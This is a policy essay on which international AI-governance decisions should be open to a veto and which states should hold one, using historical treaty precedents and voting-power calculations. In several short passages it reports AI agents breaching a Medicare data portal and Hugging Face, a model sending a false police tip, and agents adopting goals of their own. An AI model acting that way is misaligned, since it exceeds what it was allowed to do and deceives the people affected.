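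About two and a half years had passed since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. If an AI council left a training ceiling unchanged for that long, and the ceiling became three times looser in effect each year, it would end up almost sixteen times looser. However, Russia's veto can't account for the whole period. Members probably made some of the proposals well after the invasion, and SIPRI notes that agreeing on new items is often slow even without a Russian veto. Members also found quantum computers and surveillance software hard to define.

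The other members couldn't easily remove Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, the arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would either exclude Russia or continue without it. At the end of that year, Russia was still a member, and the European Commission was considering its own legal framework for new controls.

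The arrangement kept making small updates to its lists and holding technical discussions in 2023, according to SIPRI's 2024 yearbook. Russia's vetoes mainly affected new categories, which an AI body would often need because researchers keep finding new training methods.

Countries could act without Russia because export controls don't need the target's cooperation. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a machine, the buyer doesn't get it. Members of an AI body could control chip exports the same way. This approach wouldn't work for inspections, because nobody can inspect a Chinese or American data centre from outside. A lower training ceiling would fall between these two cases. The United States could impose one on its own companies after a Chinese veto, but might hesitate to hold them back while Chinese companies continued.

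### Two keys in Bosnia

In June 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council authorised the use of air power to support peacekeepers in and around six "safe areas", towns it had declared off limits to attack. NATO had the aircraft and the UN had the troops on the ground, so both had to approve a strike, an arrangement officials called the "dual key".

At first, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali held the UN's key in New York. In early 1994 he let the UN's civilian envoy in the region, Yasushi Akashi, approve close air support, meaning strikes to protect peacekeepers under attack. When peacekeepers near Bihać first asked for such support in March 1994, approval took so long that no strike happened.

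Bosnian Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. Over the next five days the Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support several times. Some requests got no further than UN headquarters in Bosnia. On the evening of 10 July a request reached General Bernard Janvier, the UN force commander in Zagreb, who decided to wait. Janvier and Yasushi Akashi, the UN envoy, approved another around midday on 11 July, and two Dutch aircraft dropped their bombs about two and a half hours later. The town fell that afternoon. The attackers threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the UN called off further strikes. In the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

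Passing the final request through both organisations took hours, but the UN's reluctance to give its approval caused a delay of days. The UN was reluctant partly because Bosnian Serb forces had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage in late May, after NATO bombed an ammunition depot near Pale. The UN's 1999 report on Srebrenica adds that officials feared being drawn into the war and starting air strikes that they couldn't stop. The report nevertheless accepts that the UN had badly misjudged the situation.

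After Srebrenica, governments kept the two-key system but changed who held the keys. Ministers meeting in London on 21 July threatened a large air campaign if Bosnian Serb forces attacked Goražde, another safe area, and NATO soon extended the threat to cover attacks on the remaining safe areas. Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN's key for air strikes from Akashi to Janvier, so military commanders now held both keys. On 28 August a shell killed about 40 people near a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, turned the UN's key in his place. NATO began bombing early on 30 August, less than two days after the attack.

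The new arrangement was only one reason for the speed. The massacre had also changed what governments were willing to do, and the UN had moved its most exposed troops out of reach before the bombing started. Still, the case suggests that two approvals can come quickly if the people who give them are close to the facts and already have their instructions. In the November draft, the inspectors who approve training runs are on site, but governments hold the veto over technical limits, and each may have to consult several ministries and companies first.

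### Delays before anyone votes

Governments can lose more time finding out about a danger than deciding what to do about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that the company took two months to detect and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

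At the rate METR measured, AI's time horizon grows by 78 percent in three months. If a breach took three months to discover, a council that voted the day after hearing about it would still be three months late. The incidents with this delay involved AI agents already at work rather than training runs, and inspectors stationed in data centres might notice a forbidden run much sooner. But they would still miss some runs, especially in small clusters that nobody monitors.

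Suppose a company takes 90 days to detect and report a problem, the experts take 7 days to study it, and the council takes either 1 day to vote or 30 days to reach consensus. Requiring consensus then adds 29 days, lengthening the process from 98 days to 127. If monitors detect the problem in one day instead, consensus adds the same 29 days but lengthens the process from 9 days to 38.

The 29 days that the veto adds do as much damage in the first case as in the second, even though they are a smaller share of the total delay. Because the time horizon grows exponentially, an extra 29 days raises it by about 20 percent whether the extra time follows a long delay or a short one. The long delay in the first case is still a good reason to fix detection first, since that would save the most time.

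The two problems can also make each other worse. If a company withholds most of the evidence for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did in METR's published study, a government with a veto can reasonably ask to see the evidence before agreeing to a limit. Experts with full access could act on evidence that governments haven't seen, but the governments would have to trust them.

### What a hasty limit would cost

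Acting quickly is less useful if the experts are wrong. For example, they might misread a test, leading the director-general to cut the training ceiling from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP as an emergency change. Developers would then have to delay planned runs between those two figures and stop some that were already under way.

Halting a training run for a month might have a fairly small direct cost for a single developer. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP that lasts a month needs about 400 H100s, which cost roughly \$12.5 million at 2025 prices. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about \$260,000. Salaries, missed contracts and delays to useful products such as medical models would add perhaps several times that amount. But developers save copies of a model during training, so they could resume a halted run later without repeating the work, and in the meantime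 use the chips for smaller runs or to run existing models.

A mistaken cut would also be short-lived. It would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, and the director-general could presumably withdraw it the same day.

Deciding whether to act at once requires the same weighing of errors as choosing a veto. If experts are right four times out of five, they should act unless a needless limit would do more than four times as much harm as waiting. Even if they are right only one time in five, they should act if waiting would do more than four times as much harm as a needless limit. A temporary cut to a training ceiling seems to pass that test fairly easily.

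Other emergency measures would be harder to undo. If the technical body wrongly banned a line of research, teams might break up within weeks, and some researchers might move to countries outside the agreement. Repeated false alarms would also make governments less willing to believe the next one. And a sudden order can provoke the people it targets, as the May 1995 air strikes did in Bosnia. A developer that expected its government to resist the order might rush to finish a training run, or hide it.

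A veto can also prolong a mistake. Suppose both members of the November council approve the mistaken cut, and a retest two months later shows that the new training method was harmless. The ceiling can return to $10^{24}$ FLOP only if neither member objects, so a government could keep the cut in place if its rival has lost more from it. Under the September draft, a majority could restore the old ceiling the day after the director-general proposed it.

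## Which decisions should be open to a veto

Vetoing a lower training ceiling does a different kind of harm from vetoing an inspection, so the two decisions don't have to fall under the same rule. Most technical security decisions, such as where to set a compute threshold, are partly political. This makes it hard to apply the common suggestion that experts decide technical questions and governments decide political ones.

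### Facts and values in a compute threshold

Setting a training ceiling at $10^{24}$ FLOP requires estimating how capable a model trained with that much compute will be and how likely it is to cause serious harm. Those are factual questions, even if nobody can answer them precisely. It also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the losses from giving up larger models, which no experiment can settle. A country with a leading AI company loses more from a low ceiling than other countries do, though a disaster could hurt them all.

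A simple model shows how far the two parts can be separated. Suppose that after $t$ years of progress, the yearly risk of a disaster under a ceiling of $T$ FLOP is

$$p = p_0\left(\frac{g^{t}\,T}{10^{24}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk on the day of signing under a ceiling of $10^{24}$, $g$ is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year, and $\alpha$ measures how steeply risk rises with capability. If governments will accept a yearly risk of $r$, the ceiling should be

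$$T = 10^{24}\left(\frac{r}{p_0}\right)^{1/\alpha} g^{-t}.$$

Experts can estimate $p_0$, $\alpha$ and $g$, but only governments can choose $r$, the risk they will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that $p_0$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 1. A government that accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 wants a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and one that accepts 1 in 1,000 wants $10^{25}$. Better measurements won't settle their disagreement. But if training becomes three times as efficient in a year, both should want to cut their ceilings to a third, because the size of the cut depends only on $g$, the rate at which efficiency improves.

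Governments could therefore argue about the level once, when they sign, and leave later cuts to the experts. They wouldn't even have to put a number on the risk they accept. The treaty could simply tell the technical body to keep the ceiling as strict in effect as it was on the first day. (The EU already lets the European Commission change the compute threshold in its AI Act, subject to objections.)

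The separation isn't perfect, because experts must decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. If they think efficiency has improved somewhere between twofold and ninefold, the new ceiling could be anywhere from $5 \times 10^{23}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Choosing the lower ceiling involves a value judgement that a needless limit is less bad than a weak one. Governments could make that judgement in advance, for example by telling the experts to use the efficiency estimate that has only a 10 percent chance of being too low.

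Even the rules for counting computation can have political effects. An H100 chip performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the technical body counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers who use 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations under the same ceiling.

The model also assumes that risk depends only on capability. If companies fix the software flaws that AI could exploit, a more capable AI system might be no more dangerous than its predecessor was, and a government could reasonably oppose an automatic cut. Governments may also change their minds about $r$ after an accident, or once they see how useful the systems are. A review every few years, with vetoes, would let them reset the level without reopening every cut in between.

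### Why technical unions gave up unanimity

According to Forethought, early international organisations required unanimity because governments thought that imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty. The technical unions, which ran services such as post and telegraphs, were an early exception. They had narrow remits and expert delegates.

A postal union could manage without unanimity. Rates and procedures need regular revision, and a unanimity rule would have let one objector hold up everyone's mail. A government that lost a vote on postage might lose some revenue, but the union had no power over its army or taxes. Delegates who knew how a postal service worked could also judge whether a proposal was practical.

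An AI body would need to revise its limits at least as often, but government representatives rather than experts would vote on its council, and it would have the authority to stop a country's largest AI project. Forethought notes that the strictest voting rules usually cover money, security and treaty amendments, and a training ceiling affects both money and security.

Older research that Forethought summarises suggests that agencies agree most easily when their functions are well defined and don't threaten individual members, and when they have objective criteria for decisions. A rule that the ceiling must fall as fast as training becomes more efficient would supply such a criterion, unlike a general power to ban dangerous research.

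### An emergency power that no government can block

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general must consult the country where the outbreak is happening and take advice from a committee of outside experts, but neither can block a declaration.

That committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China, and its members split almost evenly. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, held off declaring an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, nearly all its members favoured a declaration, and Tedros made one that day. Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 between the two meetings. No government had a veto, but the declaration still took another week because the experts disagreed and Tedros chose to wait.

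Tedros acted differently over mpox in 2022. In June, a committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July and still couldn't agree, with nine members opposed and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July regardless. Reported cases had grown from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 in roughly a month. Either a consensus rule or a majority vote of the committee would have prevented the declaration.

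Governments probably let one official, the WHO director-general, declare an international health emergency because the declaration commits them to very little. It lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations, which governments can ignore and which expire after three months unless renewed. In early 2020, many countries restricted travel from China although the WHO had advised against it.

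The director-general of an AI body could have a similar power to announce that a new training method is dangerous. The power to order developers to stop using the method would be much larger, and the WHO is a poor precedent for it.

### The Montreal Protocol as the hard case

The examples of the unions and the WHO suggest that states give up a veto when an organisation's scope is narrow or its decisions bind them only weakly. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the hardest test of this idea, because it lets a majority impose costly limits on countries that voted against them.

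Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists by making an "adjustment". The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. Governments first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the cut, as long as it has majorities among both developing and developed countries. It normally binds every party six months after the official notice. (Until 1990 the majority also had to represent half of all consumption of the chemicals, according to amendments published by the UN Environment Programme, UNEP.)

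Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By November 2004, the 1990 amendment was in force for 175 of the 188 parties, the 1992 amendment for 164, the 1997 amendment for 121, and the 1999 amendment for 84, fewer than half, according to Gehring's *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution* (2007).

Under the Protocol, governments settle questions of fact and value by the same vote. They use it to change the limits and to correct each chemical's "ozone-depleting potential", a scientific estimate of the damage a tonne of it does. These potentials are the weights used to add up a country's production, so a scientific correction can change how much the country may make.

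The Montreal Protocol does distinguish between tightening limits on familiar chemicals and limiting new ones. Gehring thinks that governments accepted binding adjustments because they already knew the chemicals and expected to phase them out. The scope was narrow enough that a government could foresee that the worst result of losing every vote would be a complete ban on those chemicals. This supports the idea that a narrow scope makes states more willing to give up a veto, but it also shows that they will sometimes do so even for expensive decisions if they can see the limits of what they are accepting.

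However, every adjustment up to 2007 had passed by consensus, so the majority rule had never been used, and Gehring could find no other treaty that had copied it. Such rules are rare. Of 491 procedures for amending environmental treaties signed by 2015, only 16 could bind a state that neither agreed nor withdrew, and most of those covered narrow or minor matters.

The vote may have made no difference, or reluctant governments may have joined the consensus because they expected to lose a vote, as Golub and Ovádek found in the EU. Either way, consensus produced some large cuts. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* records a 2007 adjustment that sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which harm both the ozone layer and the climate.

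Industry found substitutes for most ozone-depleting chemicals, but a company that wants the most capable AI model may have no substitute for a large training run. The Protocol's timetable would also be too slow for AI, because its two six-month waits add up to a year, in which a fixed training ceiling would become about three times looser in effect.

Calling a decision technical doesn't make it uncontroversial. Many environmental treaties put details in annexes that governments can change more easily than the main text. Gehring points out that some of these "technical" annexes determine whether countries may trade in elephant products or dump radioactive waste at sea. In most such treaties, a government that objects to a change can opt out without blocking it for everyone else. Such an opt-out would work badly for a training ceiling, because a country that used it could train the model the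 others feared.

### Experts who decide only the facts

Some designs avoid the problem by letting experts make findings and leaving every binding decision to governments. The findings can still put pressure on governments. According to Gehring, once a shared assessment showed that substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals existed, a country could no longer oppose limits by claiming there were none. It had to accept the limits or admit that it was protecting its own interests.

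The UN's scientific panel on AI follows this approach. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (UN, 2026). The members serve in a personal capacity and report only on non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. The American delegate still called the panel an overreach and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies (*UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

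This partly contradicts the idea that states will forgo a veto when decisions bind them little. The idea fits the 117 governments that voted yes, but the United States objected to a panel that could not bind it at all. The dispute also shifted from the panel's findings to its members, and Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert. If governments can't block what experts conclude, they will probably fight harder over who the experts are.

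Governments have much less control over the UN's AI panel than over its climate panel. They approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports, which take six to seven years to produce, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel reports every year and can publish short briefs in between. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

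The panel's independence seems to have made it faster. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief found that basic security practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Governments had no chance to veto or soften those findings. But these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, and nobody has to act on them.

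The UN scientific panel warned in its first report that by the time evidence about AI is clear, governments may have missed the chance to act on it (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). An AI security body would still need someone with the power to act on incomplete evidence.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise that the UN did not adopt. A council of 40 governments would review the experts' yearly report. Any government could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the text would take two thirds of the council, or 27 votes if all 40 voted. An AI security body could use the same rule to let a government object to a factual finding, such as how much a new training method improves efficiency, without blocking it.

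Another option is to limit the veto to basic principles. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a global organisation in which governments could veto the basic ethical standards, while independent working groups would write the technical ones. The organisation would start with the narrow aim of preventing a global catastrophe, because rivals are more likely to agree on that than on human rights or jobs.

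The weakness of this design is that broad principles decide very little. China and the United States could both accept that nobody should train a model that threatens civilisation, but disagree about whether the ceiling on training compute should be $10^{23}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP. The working groups would then make the most important decision. A veto over principles protects governments only if the principles are specific, for example if they set a starting ceiling, a rule for lowering it and a floor below which the experts cannot go.

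### Sorting the six decisions

For each decision, these cases suggest asking whether governments could foresee its worst result when they signed the treaty and whether a later vote can undo it. The answers point to one of three rules.

- **No veto.** The decision stands unless a majority of the council overturns it.
- **Delayed veto.** The decision takes effect at once and stays in force for at least thirty days. After that, any veto holder can end it.
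- **Full veto.** Nothing changes until every veto holder agrees.

| Decision | Could governments foresee the worst result? | Can a later vote undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the training ceiling within an agreed range | Yes | Yes | No veto |
| Lower it below that range | No | Yes | Delayed veto |
| Raise it | Partly | No, once a model exists | Full veto |
| Restrict a new line of research | No | Partly | Delayed veto |
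| Monitor smaller chip clusters, down to an agreed size | Yes | Mostly | No veto |
| Order a challenge inspection | Mostly | No | No veto |
| Pause a training run | Yes, if the treaty lists the tests | Yes | No veto |
| Grant an exemption | No | No, once a model exists | Full veto |

Lowering the compute threshold within an agreed range, such as from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, resembles an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. But if training became nine times as efficient each year, cuts that kept pace would reach the bottom of that range in about a year. The experts could still lower the threshold below $10^{23}$ immediately, but a government could end that cut after thirty days.

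The strongest objection comes from American law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce decisions that the Montreal Protocol's members had made after the United States ratified it. The court reasoned that if those decisions were law, Congress might have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent.

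The case concerned exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, and the court noted that Congress had expressly included adjustments when it wrote the Protocol into American law. Congress could accept a range of AI ceilings in the same way, but it might not want to. For methyl bromide, it later tied the domestic timetable to the Protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998 and ruled out anything stricter.

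Raising the ceiling should need every member state's agreement, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. But one government could then use its veto to keep a mistaken cut in place and hurt a rival. Drafters could reduce that risk by letting a majority reverse any cut within six months of its adoption and applying the full veto only to increases above the previous ceiling.

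**Restricted research.** Banning a new line of research is like adding a new chemical to the Protocol. When governments sign, they can't know which discoveries the experts will later want to restrict, so they have a good claim to a veto. The veto should be a delayed one, because a new training method could spread while governments deliberated.

However, a delayed veto may only postpone the harm. If a government ends the ban on day 31 and its researchers publish the method, no later vote can make it secret again. A full veto would be worse, since the method could spread from the first day. Removing the veto would give the experts open-ended power over science, which few governments are likely to accept.

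**Monitored clusters.** Cutting the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100 chips to 8 would require more owners to register and accept monitoring, but they could still use their chips, and a majority could relax the rule later. The main problem is privacy. Eight chips cost about \$250,000 at 2025 prices, so the rule would reach universities and small companies, and relaxing it would not erase what monitors had already learned about them. An agreed minimum size for monitored clusters would limit how many owners the rule could cover.

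**Challenge inspections.** Every other limit depends on inspections to establish the facts. A veto like the one in the November draft lets a suspected state block its own inspection. A government could reply that an inspection is irreversible too, since a rival's inspectors might learn military secrets that have nothing to do with AI. This objection is serious, but the treaty can address it by limiting what inspectors may see and how often they may come. Those limits are even more important on a council of two, where removing the veto means allowing inspections on demand.

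**Pauses.** Governments can agree in advance which test results should stop a training run, such as evidence that a model can break into well-defended networks. The technical body then only has to decide whether a model has produced those results. A pause is also easy to undo, because the developer can resume training from a saved copy.

But a long pause is a ban in practice, because other developers keep improving their models in the meantime. An independent panel could repeat the tests after thirty days, which would catch most mistakes without letting the developer's own government decide.

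A full veto makes sense for exemptions from a ban, because the ban stays in place while governments argue. The D.C. Circuit recounts that the Montreal Protocol's members deadlocked over methyl bromide exemptions in November 2003 and settled the matter at a special meeting in March 2004. They allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for sixteen kinds of use. The exemptions were for 2005, so the delay probably did little damage.

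An AI exemption may be more urgent, and a rival could block a hospital's medical model for commercial reasons or demand something in return for approving it. The council could limit this by applying its full veto only once, when it approves a category such as models trained only on medical scans, and then letting the technical body decide which projects belong in it.

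## Which states should hold the veto

A treaty that lets "each veto holder" block a decision must say which governments hold a veto. Drafters have four main options. The treaty can name the two leading AI powers, as the November draft does, or the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It can give some governments more votes than others, so that those with the most votes can block decisions alone. Or it can sort governments into blocs and let each bloc stop a decision if most of its members object.

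### Counting deciding votes

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure how a voting rule divides power. Imagine that the members of a council come out in support of a proposal one at a time, in random order. At some point one member's support turns a losing proposal into a winning one. The Shapley-Shubik index of a member is the fraction of all possible orders in which it casts that deciding vote. For member $i$ in a council of $n$,

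$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ that loses without $i$ and wins with it.

When a council of two decides by consensus, the second member to agree casts the deciding vote. Each member is equally likely to be second, so each has a voting power index of 50 percent. In a council of fifteen that decides by simple majority, the eighth member to agree casts the deciding vote, so by the same reasoning each has an index of 6.7 percent. Governments outside the council have an index of zero in both cases.

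The Security Council's rule of nine votes and five vetoes takes more work. An elected member can be decisive only if it comes ninth, after the five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, which gives the elected member an index of

$$\frac{84 \times 8! \times 6!}{15!} \approx 0.0019.$$

Each elected member of the UN Security Council has 0.19 percent of the voting power, as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index. All ten together have less than 2 percent, and the five permanent members have about 19.6 percent each.

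The index measures how members share power, but not how easily they can reach a decision. Fifteen governments would each hold 6.7 percent of the power whether they decided by consensus or by simple majority. A rough measure of how easily they can decide is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal.

| Rule | Index | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
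| Two members, consensus | 50% each | 25% |
| Fifteen members, simple majority | 6.7% each | 50% |
| Fifteen members, nine votes needed, five vetoes | 19.6% per veto holder, 0.19% per elected member | 2.6% |
| Fifteen members, consensus | 6.7% each | 0.003% |

Both measures are calculated as if governments voted at random. Real governments have allies and usually agree on routine matters, so the figures reflect only the voting rule and leave out how governments tend to vote.

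### The United States and China

A council of two represents the countries with the most to lose from a limit on AI, and the ones best able to ignore it. MIRI's argument for building an agreement around them has developed since the November draft. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain worked with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. On this view superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, so rivals have good reason to put their quarrels aside and accept heavy costs. (At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its yearly output.)

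According to the essay, deterrence also wouldn't be enough, because some companies and states may want the rewards of superintelligence so badly that no threat will stop them. The coalition therefore has to make building it impossible. That requires control of chips and data centres, which the United States and China are best placed to organise.

These examples show that enemies can cooperate, but they only weakly support giving each partner a veto. Wartime allies mostly ran their own operations without needing one another's permission. They also had an enemy they could all see, and the essay accepts that the danger from AI is not yet that clear. The essay considers it plausible that one of the two powers will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other will have only enough doubt to hesitate. Under a consensus rule, the hesitant government would decide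 how far the limits could tighten.

The arrangement would be hard to change because either state could refuse to amend the treaty. Under consensus, adding a third member would reduce each state's power index from 50 to 33 percent, so a third country that caught up with them in AI would have to persuade both to give up some of their power.

### The five permanent members

Giving vetoes to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would avoid an argument about who deserves one, since that list already exists. It would bring in two more countries with substantial AI research, Britain and France. It would also give a veto to Russia, which has a record of blocking new export controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. India, Japan, Germany and South Korea would have no veto, nor would any country in Africa or Latin America.

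According to Forethought, powerful countries insisted on a veto in the Security Council, and small ones insisted on a high number of votes so that resolutions would need some of their support. The result is a very strict rule with "gridlock by default". Five states with vetoes would also block a greater number of sound technical proposals than two would.

This list is the hardest of the four to revise. Two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. The UN added four elected seats in 1965 but has never added a permanent one. In August 2025 the General Assembly was still passing texts about fairer representation and a larger membership (*General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). An AI treaty that defined its veto holders as "the permanent members of the Security Council" would tie its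 list to the Charter's amendment process. It could instead name the five countries and set its own rule for revising the list.

### How a share of the votes becomes a veto

Weighted voting can produce a veto without the treaty ever using the word. If a decision needs a share $q$ of all votes, a member with share $w$ can block it alone whenever

$$w > 1 - q.$$

The United States can veto amendments and changes to members' quotas at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because these need an 85 percent majority and it has about 16.5 percent of the votes, just over the 15 percent needed to block them. If the required majority were 80 percent, the same share would not give it a veto. Investment decisions need 70 percent, so the United States can block them only with allies that hold roughly another 13.5 percent.

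The IMF's voting weights represent economic size. About 5 percent of the votes are basic votes, which give small countries a minimum. The rest follow each country's quota, which comes from a formula that uses its output, openness to trade and finance, variability of receipts, and reserves. Developing countries complain that this gives them too little say over loan conditions.

The IMF's quotas don't adjust automatically as economies grow, although a formula should in principle make weighted votes easy to update. The United States can also block a change that would end its own veto. Forethought reports that China and Europe now have too few votes and the United States too many, and that the 85 percent requirement is holding up a correction. To keep the weights current, a drafter would have to make the recalculation automatic, or at least exclude it from the decisions that the largest member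 can block.

A country's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its power. ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, gives the European Union 45.6 percent of the votes and six other members, including the United States and China, 9.1 percent each. If a simple majority decided, the European Union would need only one partner to win, and the other six could outvote it only if they all agreed. The European Union's power index would be 71 percent, and each of the others' would be just under 5 percent. ITER avoids some of this imbalance by requiring unanimity on its budget, its director-general and amendments.

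For AI, the harder problem is choosing what to base voting weights on. International commodity organisations could use exports and imports, which were easy to measure and closely related to their narrow work. The nearest equivalent for an AI body would be each country's stock of advanced chips, which inspectors would be counting anyway. But a government could then gain votes by building more of the capacity that the treaty is meant to limit. Weights based on population would avoid that problem and favour India and China, though the United States would be unlikely to agree to them. Weights based on economic output would give few votes to the Netherlands, even though it makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs.

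### Forethought's weighted plan

The most detailed weighted voting system proposed for AI is for a different kind of organisation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

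The plan has nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Votes would be based on equity, and the United States would have 52 percent of it. The other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that stay within the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could also buy equity but would get no votes.

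Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks Washington wouldn't join otherwise, and because the likely alternative is American dominance with no foreign check. A majority holder can also decide quickly. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. It admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

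Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone, with an index of 100 percent. These decisions apparently include changes to the compute threshold above which members need the project's approval, initially $10^{27}$ FLOP. The proposal lists enforcement, treaty amendments and the release of models as major decisions, but not changes to the threshold.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which is six out of nine. The United States could block one by itself, and so could any four founders together. However, the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. That omission could remove the main check on American power. At the outset, before anyone else has bought equity, the founders hold 67 percent of it. The United States has 52 of those 67 points, or 78 percent of the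 votes, and could make every major decision on its own. (Even if the 10 percent set aside for other countries carried votes, the United States would have 67.5 percent, just over two thirds.)

If the founders' condition were restored, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight. Its index for major decisions would drop from 100 to 44 percent, and each of the others would rise from zero to 6.9 percent. Anyone adapting this design should put that condition in the treaty text.

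Forethought also proposes checks built into the equipment, in case the United States ignores a vote. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless six founders agreed. A country that could use the shutdown switches alone would have a stronger veto than any voting rule could give it.

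A veto in an organisation that builds AI will often keep a dangerous model out of use, whereas a veto in one that restricts AI can leave a dangerously loose limit in place. The case for several veto holders is therefore stronger for Forethought's project than for the council in MIRI's November draft, at least for decisions to deploy or release a model.

Forethought wants these arrangements to be temporary, with a permanent treaty due within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite communications system. Under Intelsat's interim agreements, from 1964 to 1973, the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent. The permanent agreements then capped it at 40 percent. This is a more encouraging precedent than the IMF, though the United States would have more reason to hold on to control with AGI than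 it did with satellites.

### Vetoes for blocs of states

The International Seabed Authority gives vetoes to groups of countries with a common interest. Its council has 36 seats. Four go to the largest consumers of the kinds of minerals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Most of the other 24 go to developing countries. Each of these four groups forms a chamber, and each chamber has a veto.

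On most matters of substance, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. In a chamber of four, a majority is three. Three states that invest in mining can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support, but no government can block one alone.

The large chamber gets much less from its veto. If all 24 members belonged to it, thirteen would have to object to block a proposal, and thirteen votes against would already keep the proposal from getting two thirds of the council. On the same assumption, the index gives each member of a small chamber about 4.4 percent of the voting power and each member of the large one about 1.9 percent. Proposals pass in 2.5 percent of possible vote combinations, about the same as in the Security Council, even though power is spread over many more countries.

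Blocs are easier to keep up to date than a list of named states. When a country becomes one of the four largest investors, it can take a seat in the investors' chamber without a treaty amendment. The treaty has to define the categories well, though, and governments will argue about which one they belong to. Blocs may also fail to satisfy a great power. According to Forethought, the United States wanted weighted votes at the Seabed Authority and stayed out when it didn't get them.

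### Countries that make the chips or share the danger

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's account of how its agreement would work is a good argument for giving more countries a say. The team points out that American companies design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the memory these chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step but is progressing slowly. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, nobody else could realistically make state-of-the-art chips.

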